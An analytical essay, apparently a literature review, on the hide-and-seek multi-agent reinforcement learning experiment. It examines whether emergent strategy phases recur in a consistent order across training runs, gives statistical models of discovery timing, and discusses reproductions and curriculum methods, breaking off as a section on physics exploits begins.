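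Neither theory covers opponents that learn. As the seekers improve, a hider's regret can rise even if its own policy doesn't change. For hide-and-seek, the theories suggest at most that the simpler of two useful strategies should usually come first while the opponents stay roughly the same.

### Transitive and cyclic games

Best responses can also lead back to where they started. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, proved that any such game is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part. Symmetric means that both players have the same options, and zero-sum means that one player's gain is the other's loss. In a purely transitive game, each agent has a rating f, and agent v's result against agent w is the difference in their ratings:

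φ(v, w) = f(v) − f(w)

In a purely cyclic game, each agent's results average zero over all opponents, so every win comes with a loss somewhere else. Rock-paper-scissors is the standard example. The table gives the row player's result:

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Paper | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Scissors | −1 | 1 | 0 |

Each row adds up to zero. When an agent trains against its latest version and cycles through the three strategies, each version beats the one before it, but the fourth is the same as the first.

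Suppose players can also be novices or experts, and an expert gets 2 extra points against a novice. An expert who plays rock now beats a novice who plays paper by 2 − 1 = 1 point. Self-play will turn novices into experts and never the reverse, but the experts will keep cycling through rock, paper and scissors.

A series of strategies and counter-strategies needs a game with both transitive and cyclic parts. In a purely transitive game, the best strategy is the same against every opponent, so there are no counter-strategies, and only skill and difficulty can determine which strategies emerge first. A purely cyclic game has counter-strategies but no overall progress. *Consensus Multiplicative Weights Update* (2021) extends the split into these two parts to any two-player game, including those in which the players have different roles. For hide-and-seek, the transitive part would be a score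 for the hiders' strategy plus a score for the seekers'. The value of ramp defence depends on what the seekers do, so no such sum can fully describe the game.

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, suggest that the strategies in games people play for enjoyment form the shape of a spinning top, with height representing skill and width representing the amount of cycling at that level. The top is widest in the middle, where many styles of play beat one another in cycles. It narrows towards the upper end because few styles hold up against the strongest play, and towards the lower end because few strategies lose to everything. In an idealised version, the strategies form layers. Each strategy beats all those in lower layers, and cycles occur only within a layer.

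Czarnecki and colleagues proved that Go has a cycle at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies long, although the strategies in it are very strange. Players use their early moves to signal which strategy they are following, then win or lose on purpose according to a prearranged table.

For a more realistic test, the researchers collected about 1,000 agents for each of several games, including tic-tac-toe and Connect Four. A simple learning procedure kept a population of agents and repeatedly replaced the oldest with the weakest available agent that beat the population on average. Small populations cycled, but those above a critical size reached the strongest strategies in almost every experiment. No population was large enough in a purely cyclic game, and a single agent was enough in a purely transitive one.

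*Digital Red Queen* (2026) used language models to write programs for Core War, a game in which programs try to disable one another in shared computer memory. As new programs evolved to beat their predecessors, they became more general, and those from independent runs behaved more and more alike, a pattern that would fit the narrow upper end.

If hide-and-seek has this shape, its layers should appear in a fixed order, but the strategies within a layer could appear in any order and more than once. Czarnecki and colleagues did not test hide-and-seek, and a sequence of phases can't show whether it has this shape. Balduzzi and colleagues warn that an agent that seems inferior may belong to a cycle that researchers have only partly observed. Someone who had seen only rock and paper, for example, would conclude that paper was better. Hide-and-seek could have such a cycle if hiders spent all their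 preparation time locking boxes and had none left to build a fort, because plain chasing would then work again.

### Forgetting

Forgetting can also bring old strategies back. *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control* (2026) trained a wind-farm controller against an adversary that falsifies sensor readings. In one method, called an arms race, the controller performed worst in the fourth round, when it had forgotten how to run the farm without false readings. Under self-play, the controller's performance dipped after the first round and slowly recovered, but the adversary eventually dominated the controller.

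The usual remedy is to train against older opponents. In one form, fictitious self-play, an agent trains against an equal mix of all its previous versions (*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, 2025). A rock-paper-scissors agent that has played rock and then paper would next face an equal mix of the two. Against that mix, paper earns 0.5 on average, scissors 0 and rock −0.5, so the agent stays with paper instead of switching to scissors. As the history grows, each new version changes the mix less, and the mix approaches equal shares of rock, paper and scissors, against which no choice is better than another.

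The drawback is that the agent plays many games against opponents too weak for it to learn from. Prioritised fictitious self-play therefore chooses opponents according to x, the agent's chance of beating each one. One version weights each opponent by (1 − x)² to concentrate on the hardest. If an agent beats three old opponents 90%, 50% and 10% of the time, it plays about 1%, 23% and 76% of its games against them. Another version uses x(1 − x), which favours evenly matched opponents and gives shares of about 21%, 58% and 21%.

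*ShuttleArena* (2026) trained agents to play simulated badminton, mainly against recent opponents for the first 3 million steps. Performance tended to level off near that point, so for the next 3 million steps most opponents came from a wider range of older versions. Overfitting to the latest style of play could explain the plateau, but there may be other causes.

Baker and colleagues describe no pool of old opponents for hide-and-seek, and the algorithm used each stretch of play for at most four rounds of updates, so the agents learned almost entirely from current play. They still went through six phases with no reported return to an earlier one. A likely reason is that the hiders' later strategies include the earlier ones. In the sixth phase, the hiders still lock the ramps and build a fort, so they keep practising both. The seekers get less practice at pushing a ramp up to a fort, because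 the hiders have locked the ramps. If the seekers lost that skill, the hiders could stop locking ramps without losing reward, and the old attack would become worth learning again.

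## How consistent the order is across runs

The incentives and skills in hide-and-seek allow the six phases to occur in three different orders, depending on when the hiders learn to secure the ramps. Only repeated training can show whether runs follow the same order. The evidence comes from three runs of the original game, several variants that Baker and colleagues trained, and a few attempts by other researchers to recreate the experiment.

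### What three runs can prove

Baker and colleagues plot three seeds with a single set of phase boundaries and list no onset times for individual seeds. They describe the six phases as one progression and mention no run that departed from it, so it is reasonable to infer that all three runs followed the same order, but they do not report measuring this. Checking it would mean working out the order from each run's dotted line, which is difficult for box surfing because it barely changes the statistics.

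Suppose that they did. If a share p of all possible runs follows this order, the chance that n independent runs all follow it is pⁿ. When p is low, an unbroken series of matches is unlikely, so researchers can rule out any p that would produce one less than 5% of the time. The lowest value they can't rule out is the one-sided 95% lower bound:

p = 0.05^(1/n)

For three runs, this is about 0.37. Three matching runs are therefore compatible with an order that only 37% of runs follow.

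| Matching runs, with no exceptions | Lower bound on the share of runs with this order |
|---|---|
| 3 | 37% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 29 | 90% |
| 59 | 95% |

To show that at least 90% of runs follow the order, researchers need 29 runs that all match, or 46 runs if one does not. This assumes that they decided in advance what counts as a match and reported every run.

It takes much less evidence to show that the order isn't completely random. Six phases can come in 720 orders, and if all were equally likely, the second and third runs would both match the first only about once in 518,000 attempts. But nobody would expect some of these orders, such as hiders defending against ramps before seekers use them. The incentives and skills allow only three orders, and if those were equally likely, three runs would agree one time in nine. The three seeds therefore add only modest evidence that ramp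 defence tends to come before box surfing, and the rest of the order was predictable from the game.

### Changing the arena

In the full game, the teams, boxes, walls and starting positions vary between episodes. Baker and colleagues removed some of this variation, kept the batch size (the amount of play that goes into each update) the same, and counted the phases that emerged.

| Agents per team | Boxes | Box shapes | Starting positions | Walls | Phases |
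|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 3–9 | Random | Random | Random | 6 |
| 1 | 3–9 | Random | Random | Random | 6 |
| 1 | 7 | Fixed | Random | Random | 6 |
| 1–3 | 3–9 | Random | Random | None | 4 |
| 1 | 3–9 | Random | Random | None | 2, with boxes as movable shields |
| 1 | 7 | Fixed | Random | None | 2, with boxes as movable shields |
| 1 | 7 | Fixed | Fixed | None | 2 |

Team size affected the number of phases only in the open arena. With random walls, all six phases emerged even with one agent on each team and the same seven boxes in every game. Without walls, games with one to three agents per team went through four phases, and one-on-one games went through only two. This is probably because walls leave a lone hider with much less to build. In one game the paper illustrates, a single hider makes a fort from two boxes and an interior wall. In the open, it would have to surround itself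 with boxes in the same 96 preparation steps.

Baker and colleagues conclude that the autocurriculum is fairly robust as long as the environment is random enough. The table only partly supports this, because removing the walls takes away building material as well as randomness. None of the settings keeps the walls in the same place from game to game, which would separate the two effects.

The results are also weaker evidence about the order of the phases than about their number. The four phases in the open arena are presumably the first four, but the paper doesn't name them. It doesn't give the number of seeds or the length of training for each setting either. The original agents took about 270 million episodes to get from ramp defence to box surfing, so a run with four phases may have needed more training to reach the fifth.

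### Changing the game

The quadrant arena is closer to a test with fixed walls. It has one room in a corner, and only the number and position of the room's doors change between games. The seekers always start outside. The first four phases emerged in the usual order, both there and in the version that Chen and colleagues trained. So the fixed walls didn't prevent these phases, although the rest of the arena was also simpler.

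The agents' actions differed, however. Hiders in the quadrant pushed the boxes into the doorways, and later pulled the ramp into the room before closing the last gap, rather than gathering boxes into a fort and locking the ramps far away. The phases match only if "fort building" means shutting the seekers out and "ramp defence" means keeping the ramp from them. Under narrower definitions, the quadrant agents learned different strategies, so the order can't be compared.

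Baker and colleagues gave hiders a second goal by placing five pellets of food in the middle of the arena. Each pellet could provide a reward of +1 per step, which all the hiders shared. Hiders could eat only after the preparation time, and only when the food was close and visible and no seeker could see any hider. They learned to build their fort around the food.

This game also produced the first four phases in the usual order, and each phase shows up in the amount of food eaten. Consumption fell as the seekers learned to chase and rose when the hiders began to build forts. It levelled off once the seekers used ramps, then rose again as the hiders learned to defend against them. With the extra reward, the hiders built their forts in different places, but fort building came at the same point in the sequence.

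In a harder version, each pellet disappeared when a hider came near, and a new one appeared elsewhere in a central square. Three hiders had eight long boxes. They built a fort around the whole square when its sides were a fifth or a sixth as long as the arena's, but at a quarter, they ignored the food and built a small fort for themselves. A modest change in the square's size therefore changed the strategy that the agents settled on. This game had no ramps, so it can't test the later part of the order.

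The food-protection game changed the rules much more. Seekers received +3 for each of 50 pellets they collected, and hiders lost the same amount. Only the three hiders could move for the first 100 of 200 steps, and they had to stay still for the last 60 while the two seekers kept collecting. During the first 100 steps, the hiders pushed the motionless seekers into a corner and walled them in with long boxes. Two hiders pushed while the third followed at a distance, then fetched a box without blocking the others' way out. The researchers had expected the hiders to build a large fort over as much of the food as possible.

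The trap emerged again when the researchers changed the penalty that kept hiders away from the outer walls. Without the penalty, one hider stayed inside the trap with the seekers. When the penalty applied throughout the game, the hiders stayed near the centre and pushed the seekers with a long box. An unexpected strategy can therefore still emerge repeatedly. But these rules reward something different from hide-and-seek, so the trap doesn't show that the order of phases in hide-and-seek is unstable.

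### Reordering, stopping early and substitution

In some runs, agents get only partway through the usual sequence of phases, and in others they adopt a strategy that isn't in the sequence. No published run shows the same phases beginning in a different order.

| Change to the experiment | Result | Departure |
|---|---|---|
| Much smaller batches | No ramp defence in the allotted episodes | Early stop |
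| Value function sees only what the agent sees | No ramp defence within the same computing budget | Early stop |
| Quadrant arena | Four phases | Early stop |
| No walls, one to three agents per team | Four phases | Early stop |
| No walls, one agent per team | Two phases, in most settings with boxes as shields | Early stop and substitution |
| No boundary | Hiders flee behind a wall that they carry | Substitution |
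| Seekers collect food | Hiders trap the seekers | Substitution |

Some of the runs that stopped at an early phase may only have been slow. OpenAI reports that agents trained with batches an eighth or a quarter of the default size never reached ramp defence within their allotted episodes. These observations are censored, meaning that the phase hadn't begun when the experiment ended but might have begun later. The same is true of the agents whose value function received no information about hidden objects, which got as far as ramp use. In the quadrant, by contrast, further training would probably not have led to surfing, because the hiders' defence leaves the seekers without a ramp or a box.

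Every substitution followed a change in the rules or the arena, such as the missing boundary that Dharna and colleagues describe. No one has reported two runs of the same version of hide-and-seek in which one seed led to forts and the other to shields. If the choice between them depended on chance, the variation would be clearest in settings where both work about equally well. The open arena with two agents per team might be one such setting, since it lies between the settings that produced two and four phases.

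The lack of any reported reordering is weaker evidence of a consistent order than it seems. One sentence in the appendix to Chen and colleagues' paper puts ramp defence before ramp use, but this is almost certainly a slip, because the rest of the paper puts ramp use first. More importantly, their method would miss many departures from the order. They divide training at turning points in the hiders' reward, then name each successive stretch after the next phase in OpenAI's sequence. If the seekers had got into the fort without a ramp, the fall in the hiders' reward would still have been labelled ramp use.

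A proper test of consistency would define each phase by what the agents do with boxes and ramps, set the threshold for its onset before training, and list the onset times for every seed. It would also include runs that never reached a phase, because leaving them out would make the order look more consistent than it is.

### Reproductions by other researchers

OpenAI released the game but not the large-scale system that trained the agents, so anyone repeating the experiment has to build or adapt a training system. In May 2024, a user asked on OpenAI's code page whether anyone could reproduce the training.

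*SRL* is the closest reproduction. It used the same environment settings, network and PPO settings as the original, and its agents went through the first four phases in the same order. It also trained agents in an arena twice as large, where hiders had to search further for boxes and ramps in the same preparation time. Those agents also reached ramp defence, but the published graph for that arena shows only the number of ramps locked during preparation, not the three earlier phases.

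The SRL researchers measured how quickly agents reached ramp defence and reported no results for box surfing. They averaged results over five seeds in their tests on other games but did not state how many they used for hide-and-seek. Chen and colleagues also gave no seed count for their hide-and-seek results. Yi Wu co-wrote both papers and OpenAI's original, so neither reproduction is fully independent.

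*Replication of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for the "Hide and Seek" Problem* (Kamal, Niazi and Afzal, 2023) provides less evidence on order, despite its title. Its agents could fly like drones, which made ramps pointless. The hiders first ran away and then learned to block doors and windows. The researchers match these behaviors to OpenAI's first two phases, and they count flying through a window as ramp use.

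Much of this order came from the training schedule. The hiders passed through four levels of increasing difficulty and received a reward for closing a door or window. An episode also restarted as soon as an agent succeeded at the next strategy. The seekers first trained against hiders that fled and then against hiders that built forts. Without the levels, the hiders only ran away, but that experiment lasted 3.3 million steps, while OpenAI's hiders needed about 6 billion steps (25 million episodes of 240 steps) before they built forts. The comparison shows that the levels sped up learning, but it was much too short to show that forts wouldn't have emerged without them.

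*AgentGarten* also reports shelter building and ramp use, but its agents start from a pretrained model, so its results can't show the order in which agents learn these strategies from scratch.

Most of the available runs support the same order for the first four phases. The main game provides three runs. Seven more come from counting one run for each other setting that reached ramp defence in the usual sequence: two arenas with random walls and one agent per team, agents with separate policies, the quadrant, the game with fixed food, SRL's reproduction, and that of Chen and colleagues. Ten matching runs would put the lower bound on the probability of this order at 74%. Six runs, all from OpenAI, showed all six phases in order, which gives a lower bound of 61%. These figures are generous because they treat different games as repetitions of one experiment and assume that nobody left out a failed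 run.

More runs would now be practical. Shacklett, Rosenzweig and colleagues (2023), in *An Extensible, Data-Oriented Architecture for High-Performance, Many-World Simulation*, rebuilt the game in Madrona, a system that simulates thousands of games at once on a graphics processor. With three hiders and two seekers, it ran 1.9 million steps per second on one processor, about 270 times as fast as OpenAI's released version on a 32-thread desktop computer. The researchers estimate that the 115 billion steps needed for all the phases would take about a day and a half. They did not report training agents through the phases, so their work does not reproduce the original result.

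At that speed, 29 runs would take one processor about six weeks. However, the new version uses different physics code. Forts and ramps should work much as before, but box surfing depends on exactly how the simulator lets an agent move while holding the box it stands on. If surfing didn't appear in Madrona, researchers would first have to check whether the simulator's physics allowed it.

### From a repeated order to path dependence

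The rules of hide-and-seek could produce the same order of strategies across runs even if early chance events had a large effect on what the agents finally learned. For example, defending ramps gives hiders no advantage until seekers use them, however sensitive learning is to chance. So even if 29 runs did follow the same order, that would not show that hide-and-seek has low path dependence.

Ramp defence and box surfing are the only pair that could swap places, but even their order would reveal little about whether luck decides the timing. If each discovery were a matter of luck, the average waits suggest that surfing would come first in about one run in 28. Ramp defence would then come first in all of three runs about 90% of the time, since (27/28)³ ≈ 0.90, and in all of 29 runs about a third of the time. Agreement across this many runs therefore can't be strong evidence that luck doesn't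 matter.

Runs can also produce the same strategy even when their networks have learned different things. The best available evidence of what the networks learned comes from five tests that Baker and colleagues gave to policies from each phase. The first-phase policy was extremely good at Object Counting, far better than policies from later phases or agents trained in other ways. The agents lost this ability as they got better at hide-and-seek, so watching them play would not have revealed the loss.

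This compares phases, not separate runs in the same phase. It shows that an ability can appear and disappear without any obvious sign in the game, which makes hidden differences between runs plausible but doesn't demonstrate them. The copies of BERT that Hubinger discussed are a clearer case because they differed on new tests. To look for such differences in hide-and-seek, researchers could give the five tests to sixth-phase agents from many seeds and compare the variation between runs with the variation when one agent repeats the tests.

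Another approach is cross-play, in which agents from separate runs play each other. If hiders do well against their own seekers but badly against seekers from another run, the two runs have learned different versions of the same strategy. Chen and colleagues used cross-play for a chasing game and simulated football, matching three seeds of one training method against three of another. They report no cross-play results for hide-and-seek.

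Their football agents show that one strategy name can cover different behaviours. In one exercise, three attackers faced a defender and a goalkeeper, and the best plan was to shoot equally often from the top, middle and bottom of the pitch. Agents trained with one method shot from the top and middle, while those trained with two others shot only from the bottom. All of them would count as having reached a "shooting" phase. The agents differed in training method as well as seed, so this example doesn't isolate the effect of chance.

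The most direct test of path dependence would be to save a copy of the agents from each of several runs, for example when fort building begins, and continue training from each copy several times with different random seeds. If agents trained from the same copy end up more alike than agents trained from different copies, some effect of early training has lasted. If they are no more alike, later training has erased the differences, at least those the tests can detect. Either result is possible even if every run goes through the six phases in the same order.

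## What sets the timing, and how much it varies

Runs that go through the same phases in the same order may still reach them at very different times, and the published onset times for hide-and-seek don't show how much the times vary. A simple model can suggest what to expect by dividing the wait for a new phase into two steps. First the agents discover the new strategy by chance, and then reward makes it grow from a rare accident into their usual way of playing.

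### Discovery and growth

Suppose the agents have the same small probability p of discovering a strategy in every episode. The chance that they first discover it in episode k is

P(k) = (1 − p)^(k − 1) × p

The wait follows a geometric distribution with an average of 1/p episodes. When p is small, the standard deviation is almost as large as the average, and the distribution is nearly exponential, so the chance of waiting longer than t episodes is about e^(−pt).

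Waits of this kind vary widely. One run in twenty makes the discovery in less than about 5% of the average wait, and another one in twenty takes about three times the average or longer. Time already spent waiting doesn't shorten the expected time remaining, so a run that has gone 200 million episodes without the discovery will, on average, take as long from that point as a run where the search has just begun.

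Growth is much more regular. Let x be the probability that the agents use the new strategy when they have the chance, and let s combine the strategy's advantage in reward with the speed of learning. In the standard logistic model,

dx/dt = s × x × (1 − x)

A strategy that starts at a low probability x₀ reaches 50% after about ln(1/x₀)/s updates. With s = 0.1 and x₀ = 0.001, this takes 69 updates. If x₀ is ten times lower, it takes 92, only a third longer. The more the timing varies between seeds, the more this suggests that the wait is mainly for the strategy to be discovered rather than for it to grow.

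Biologists use the same two steps to model evolution. In *Evolution in the weak-mutation limit* (2021), Bakhtin, Katsnelson and colleagues analyse a population of N individuals with a low mutation rate λ. If k beneficial mutations are available, the next one takes about 1/(kλN) to appear and then about (ln N)/s to take over. When mutations are rare enough, the population spends most of its time waiting for the next one and changes in short bursts. Hide-and-seek also has long periods with no new strategy. But the biological model gives each type a fixed fitness, while the value of a counter-strategy depends on the opponent. The wait for ramp defence can begin only after the seekers start using ramps.

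A new mutation can also die out before it spreads. The simulations in *Module-Selection Balance in the Evolution of Modular Organisms* use a standard formula for its chance of survival, which in a large population is about 2s for a small fitness advantage s. A mutation with a 1% advantage therefore disappears about 98% of the time. Learning agents can lose a discovery too. A seeker may get over a wall by accident, but its reward also depends on everything else in the game, so the next update may not make climbing more likely. In the model, p should therefore be the probability of a discovery that lasts, which may be much lower than the probability of a single success.

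The logistic formula is only an approximation for policy-gradient methods. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) shows that one variant, the natural policy gradient, follows the replicator equation, an evolutionary model that gives logistic growth when there are two strategies. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) derives the same result and describes the ordinary gradient as a "warped" version of it. For two strategies, the ordinary gradient works out as

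dx/dt = 2s × x² × (1 − x)²

A rare strategy now takes roughly 1/(2s × x₀) updates to become common. In the example above, that is about 5,000 updates instead of 69. If the starting probability is ten times lower, the wait is about ten times longer.

So growth under the ordinary gradient can also vary a lot between seeds. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) gives an example with three actions. When the best action started at a probability of 5%, the policy was close to optimal after 100 updates, but at 1% it first moved towards an inferior action and took more than 7,000 updates to escape. PPO follows neither formula exactly, because it rescales the advantages in each batch and limits how far probabilities move.

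### How far apart the runs could be

The intervals reported for hide-and-seek can serve as average waits for four of the six phases. The calculation below is a model that assumes each wait is entirely discovery and that the waits are independent and exponentially distributed.

| New phase | Average wait (millions of episodes) | Standard deviation | Share of total variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fort building | 25 | 25 | 1% |
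| Ramp use | 75 | 75 | 7% |
| Ramp defence | 10 | 10 | 0.1% |
| Box surfing | 270 | 270 | 92% |
| All four | 380 | 282 | 100% |

The averages add up to 380 million episodes. For independent waits, the variances (the squares of the standard deviations) also add up, so the standard deviation of the total is

√(25² + 75² + 10² + 270²) ≈ 282

Nearly all of this comes from the last wait. According to the model, nine runs in ten would begin box surfing between 80 million and 930 million episodes. If researchers stopped every run at 500 million episodes, about a quarter would not have begun box surfing. In a set of three runs, all three would have begun by then only about 43% of the time.

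In the model, the shortest of three waits for box surfing averages 90 million episodes and the longest 495 million. The three original runs may have been more alike, since Baker and colleagues drew one set of phase boundaries for all three seeds, which would make little sense if the runs had been so far apart. Onset times for each seed would show whether they were. If all three waits for surfing fell within 50 million episodes of one another, that would be strong evidence against the model, which produces such a result only about 3% of the time.

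The wait for a strategy would vary less if it depended on several smaller discoveries. Suppose surfing took nine discoveries in a row, each with an average wait of 30 million episodes. The average total wait would still be 270 million, but the standard deviation would fall from 270 million to 90 million. This could happen if seekers gained something from each part of the manoeuvre, such as getting onto a box or moving it a short way while standing on it. A standard deviation between seeds that is close to the average wait therefore suggests that agents found the strategy through a single lucky discovery, while a much smaller standard deviation suggests many small steps or slow growth.

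### Averages that hide sudden changes

When runs have different onset times, their average can look gradual even if every run changed suddenly, as with ladder use in the castle game. With many runs, the average at any time is simply the share of runs that have already switched to the new strategy. If the waits are exponential with mean m, this share is

1 − e^(−t/m)

This curve reflects chance across the group and doesn't show how any one agent learned. It resembles the learning curve of an agent that improves with practice because it rises quickly and then levels off.

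*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) found a similar effect across model sizes. The models learned to add numbers with their digits reversed and were then tested on longer numbers. Runs that differed only in seed tended to either succeed or fail. As the models got larger, average accuracy rose fairly smoothly, but the most common result jumped. Researchers who train only one or a few seeds are likely to see something close to the most common result, so progress can look more abrupt to them than it is across all seeds.

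Averaging can also hide changes within a single run. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) split up a model's average prediction error and found many abrupt improvements that were not visible in the overall curve. The hide-and-seek statistics average over games with different numbers of agents and boxes. Hiders might learn to lock every box in games with three boxes long before they can with nine. The average number of locked boxes would then rise slowly, even if the change was sudden in each kind of game. To avoid both problems, researchers can plot each kind of game separately and align the runs by onset time before averaging.

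### Measurements across seeds

Recent multi-agent studies show that seeds can differ greatly at a fixed point in training, but they give less evidence of when those differences began. In *Territory Paint Wars*, Singh (2026) trained agents with ten seeds on a game in which two players paint tiles on a 10 × 10 grid and can lock tiles permanently. The agents learned with PPO, using self-play in four games out of five and an opponent that moved at random in the rest. After 12,000 episodes, their win rates against a random opponent ranged from 55.7% to 93.9%, averaging 77.1% with a standard deviation of 12.6 percentage points. Most seeds played only 100 test games, but luck in those games would account for only about a tenth of the variance.

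Singh attributes the range to differences in learning speed, since the two weakest agents were still improving when training stopped. That is plausible, but testing at a single point in training can't distinguish a slow run from one that will never catch up, or a run that has yet to improve from one that has already declined. In an earlier version without random opponents, the win rate against a random player reached 73.5% at 8,000 episodes, then fell to 21.6% by 12,000. The two learning agents won about half their games against each other throughout, so their self-play results didn't show the drop.

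Some studies deliberately leave out slow or unsuccessful runs. For two of its experiments, *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (2025) trained five seeds for each environment layout and kept the agent with the highest final return. This is reasonable for studying what a capable agent can do, but not for studying timing. If the time to discovery is exponentially distributed, the fastest of five runs takes, on average, a fifth of the mean time.

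Onset times can vary much less when discovery plays little part. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) studied when language models develop induction heads, parts of the network that help continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. Onset times differed little across the three seeds in each of six training setups, and a formula based on batch size and the length of the text passages predicted them well for every seed. Under the two-step model, this may be because ordinary text contains repeated patterns from the start, so the language model doesn't have to produce a rare behaviour before it can learn from it, whereas a seeker has to surf before it can learn that surfing works. *AgentGarten* argues that agents that start from a pretrained model may also avoid much of this wait.

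None of these studies gives onset times by seed for a series of competing strategies, so the model's prediction for hide-and-seek remains untested.

### Batch size and the value function

Baker and colleagues measured how several changes to training affected the time to reach ramp defence. Their default model, with 1.6 million parameters and a batch size of 64,000, took 132.3 million episodes and 34 hours. The reported intervals imply a lower figure of 110 million episodes. Chance could easily explain the difference, because the first three waits together have a standard deviation of about 80 million episodes in the exponential model. The two figures may also be based on different criteria for when the phase began.

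The batch size counts chunks of ten consecutive steps, so a batch of 64,000 contains 640,000 steps, or about 2,700 full episodes. Larger batches greatly reduced the training time in hours because the agents needed fewer updates. They had little effect on the number of episodes needed, as long as the batch size was at least 32,000. The agents trained with batch sizes of 16,000 and 8,000 never reached ramp defence in the episodes OpenAI allotted.

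The failure of small batches suggests that agents have trouble keeping strategies as well as finding them. A million episodes contain the same number of attempts however they are grouped, so batch size would make little difference if discovery depended only on the number of attempts. Random noise in an update shrinks with the square root of the batch size, so cutting the batch from 64,000 to 16,000 doubles the noise. The signal from a few successful games may then be too weak to change the policy reliably. Another possible explanation is that the same learning rate doesn't suit both large and small batches.

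Better advantage estimates also reduce noise. This may be why agents got no further than ramp use when their value function had no information about hidden objects. The hiders' advantage estimates were presumably worse at separating the effect of moving a ramp from the effect of the seekers playing badly.

The network's design also affected timing. A network with attention reached ramp defence in fewer episodes than a simpler one with a similar number of parameters, but it took slightly more hours because each update required more computation.

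The computer system that runs the training can also change the onset time. Agents trained with *SRL* reached ramp defence up to three times as fast as those trained with OpenAI's system when CPUs ran the agents' networks, and up to five times as fast with GPUs. The faster version also needed fewer steps of play. The *SRL* researchers attribute this partly to fresher data. In a large system, the policy may change between when a game is played and when the algorithm learns from it, and a faster system reduces this delay. With the same computing resources, agents took almost twice as long to reach ramp defence in the arena with twice the area.

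Comparisons between experiments can be badly wrong if the units differ. Kamal and colleagues report that their hiders learned to build shelters after 2.3 million steps, compared with 25 million for OpenAI's hiders, but OpenAI's figure counts episodes of 240 steps each.

### The design of the game

The rules and objects can affect timing by making a strategy easier or harder to discover. Baker and colleagues found that changing the minimum number of elongated boxes, or giving each agent its own locks instead of letting teammates share them, could drastically increase the amount of training needed. They give no figures for either change. Long boxes cover more of a gap, so hiders need fewer of them to build a fort. If a hider had a one-in-ten chance of placing each box correctly, a fort that needed three boxes would take ten times as many attempts as one that needed two.

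In the food games, the number of samples varied widely before the hiders built a fort around the whole central square or trapped the seekers in a corner.

| Game | Version | Samples (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| Fort around moving food | Square a sixth as wide as the arena | 15 |
| Fort around moving food | Square a fifth as wide | 45 |
| Fort around moving food | Square a quarter as wide | Strategy did not appear |
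| Food protection | No penalty for hiders near the walls | 35 |
| Food protection | Penalty after the preparation time | 70 |
| Food protection | Penalty throughout | 140 |

If a sample is one step of play, 70 billion samples equal 350 million episodes of the food-protection game. That is close to the number of episodes it took for box surfing to appear in the main game.

The differences make sense because a larger square needs a longer wall, and a penalty near the outer walls discourages hiders from pushing the seekers into a corner. Making the square a fifth wider tripled the number of samples needed. Two figures are not enough to establish a trend, but if this one continued, a square a quarter as wide as the arena would need about 170 billion samples, so the strategy might just have needed more training. However, Baker and colleagues say that the hiders had settled on building a small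 fort and ignoring the food.

Chance could also have produced much of the variation. Baker and colleagues don't say how many seeds they trained for each version. If they trained only one and the waits are exponentially distributed, two runs of the same game would differ by a factor of two or more about two-thirds of the time, and by a factor of three or more half the time. Three identical versions of the food-protection game would come out in the expected order by chance one time in six. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change that doubles an exponential wait, researchers would need about 33 runs of each version. If the wait consists of nine equal steps, four runs of each would be enough.

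### Starting games from useful positions

If agents spend most of training waiting to reach a rare situation, starting some games in that situation should shorten the wait. This is the idea behind subgame curriculum learning, which Chen and colleagues tested on hide-and-seek. A subgame is the rest of a game from a given position. The method stores positions that the agents have reached and starts new games from those that offer the most useful practice.

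The researchers explain the benefit with a repeated game of rock-paper-scissors. The first player must win n rounds in a row to receive a reward of 1. A loss or draw ends the game with no reward for either side. If both players choose at random, the first player wins each round with probability 1/3 and the whole game with probability (1/3)ⁿ. For ten rounds, that is one game in 59,049. The agents rarely see the later rounds and almost never receive a reward, so the number of samples ordinary training needs grows exponentially with n.

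Restarting from stored positions avoids this exponential growth. After the first player wins round one, new games can begin at round two, and after another win, at round three. Each new round takes three attempts on average, so the agents reach the last of ten rounds after about 27 samples. They then learn the rounds in reverse order, starting with the last because winning it brings an immediate reward. Once the agents know what reaching the last round is worth, they can treat the round before it as a one-round game with that value as the reward. Chen and colleagues calculate that each round takes fewer than about 65 samples to learn, so the total number of samples grows in proportion to n and stays below 700 for ten rounds. Their experiments with one to ten rounds, averaged over ten seeds, confirmed the change from exponential to linear growth.

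Restarts should make the wait more regular as well as shorter. When the first player has to win ten rounds in a single attempt, the number of games before the first success has a standard deviation of about 59,000, as large as its average. With restarts, reaching the last round takes 27 samples on average, with a standard deviation of only about 7, because nine short waits replace the one long wait and their random variations partly cancel out.

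In a complex game, nobody knows in advance which positions are useful to start from. The algorithm therefore more often selects positions where the value function's estimates have changed quickly since the last check, or where several value functions give different estimates. Both are signs that the agents still have something to learn there. The algorithm starts 70% of games from stored positions and the rest in the normal way, so the agents still practise the full game. The method works only if the simulator can start a game from any stored position.

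In the quadrant version of hide-and-seek, the algorithm chose starting positions that matched the agents' current phase. During fort building, many games started with the hiders already inside the room, where they could practise blocking the door with the box. During ramp use, many started with the seeker close to the room's walls. The agents went through all four phases with half as many samples as ordinary self-play needed.

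This saving is large, but far smaller than in rock-paper-scissors. One likely reason is that the quadrant game already places agents and objects at random, so some ordinary games also begin in useful positions. The agents also have to learn how to move the ramp and when to use it, and starting next to the wall shortens only part of that learning.

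## How agents come to exploit the physics

Box surfing, the phase with the longest wait before it, is a physics exploit, meaning a strategy that relies on a simulator rule or error whose consequences the designers did not intend. Agents learn such exploits the same way they learn any other strategy. But there are some exploits that the opponent cannot counter, and these can end an autocurriculum.

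### How box surfing works

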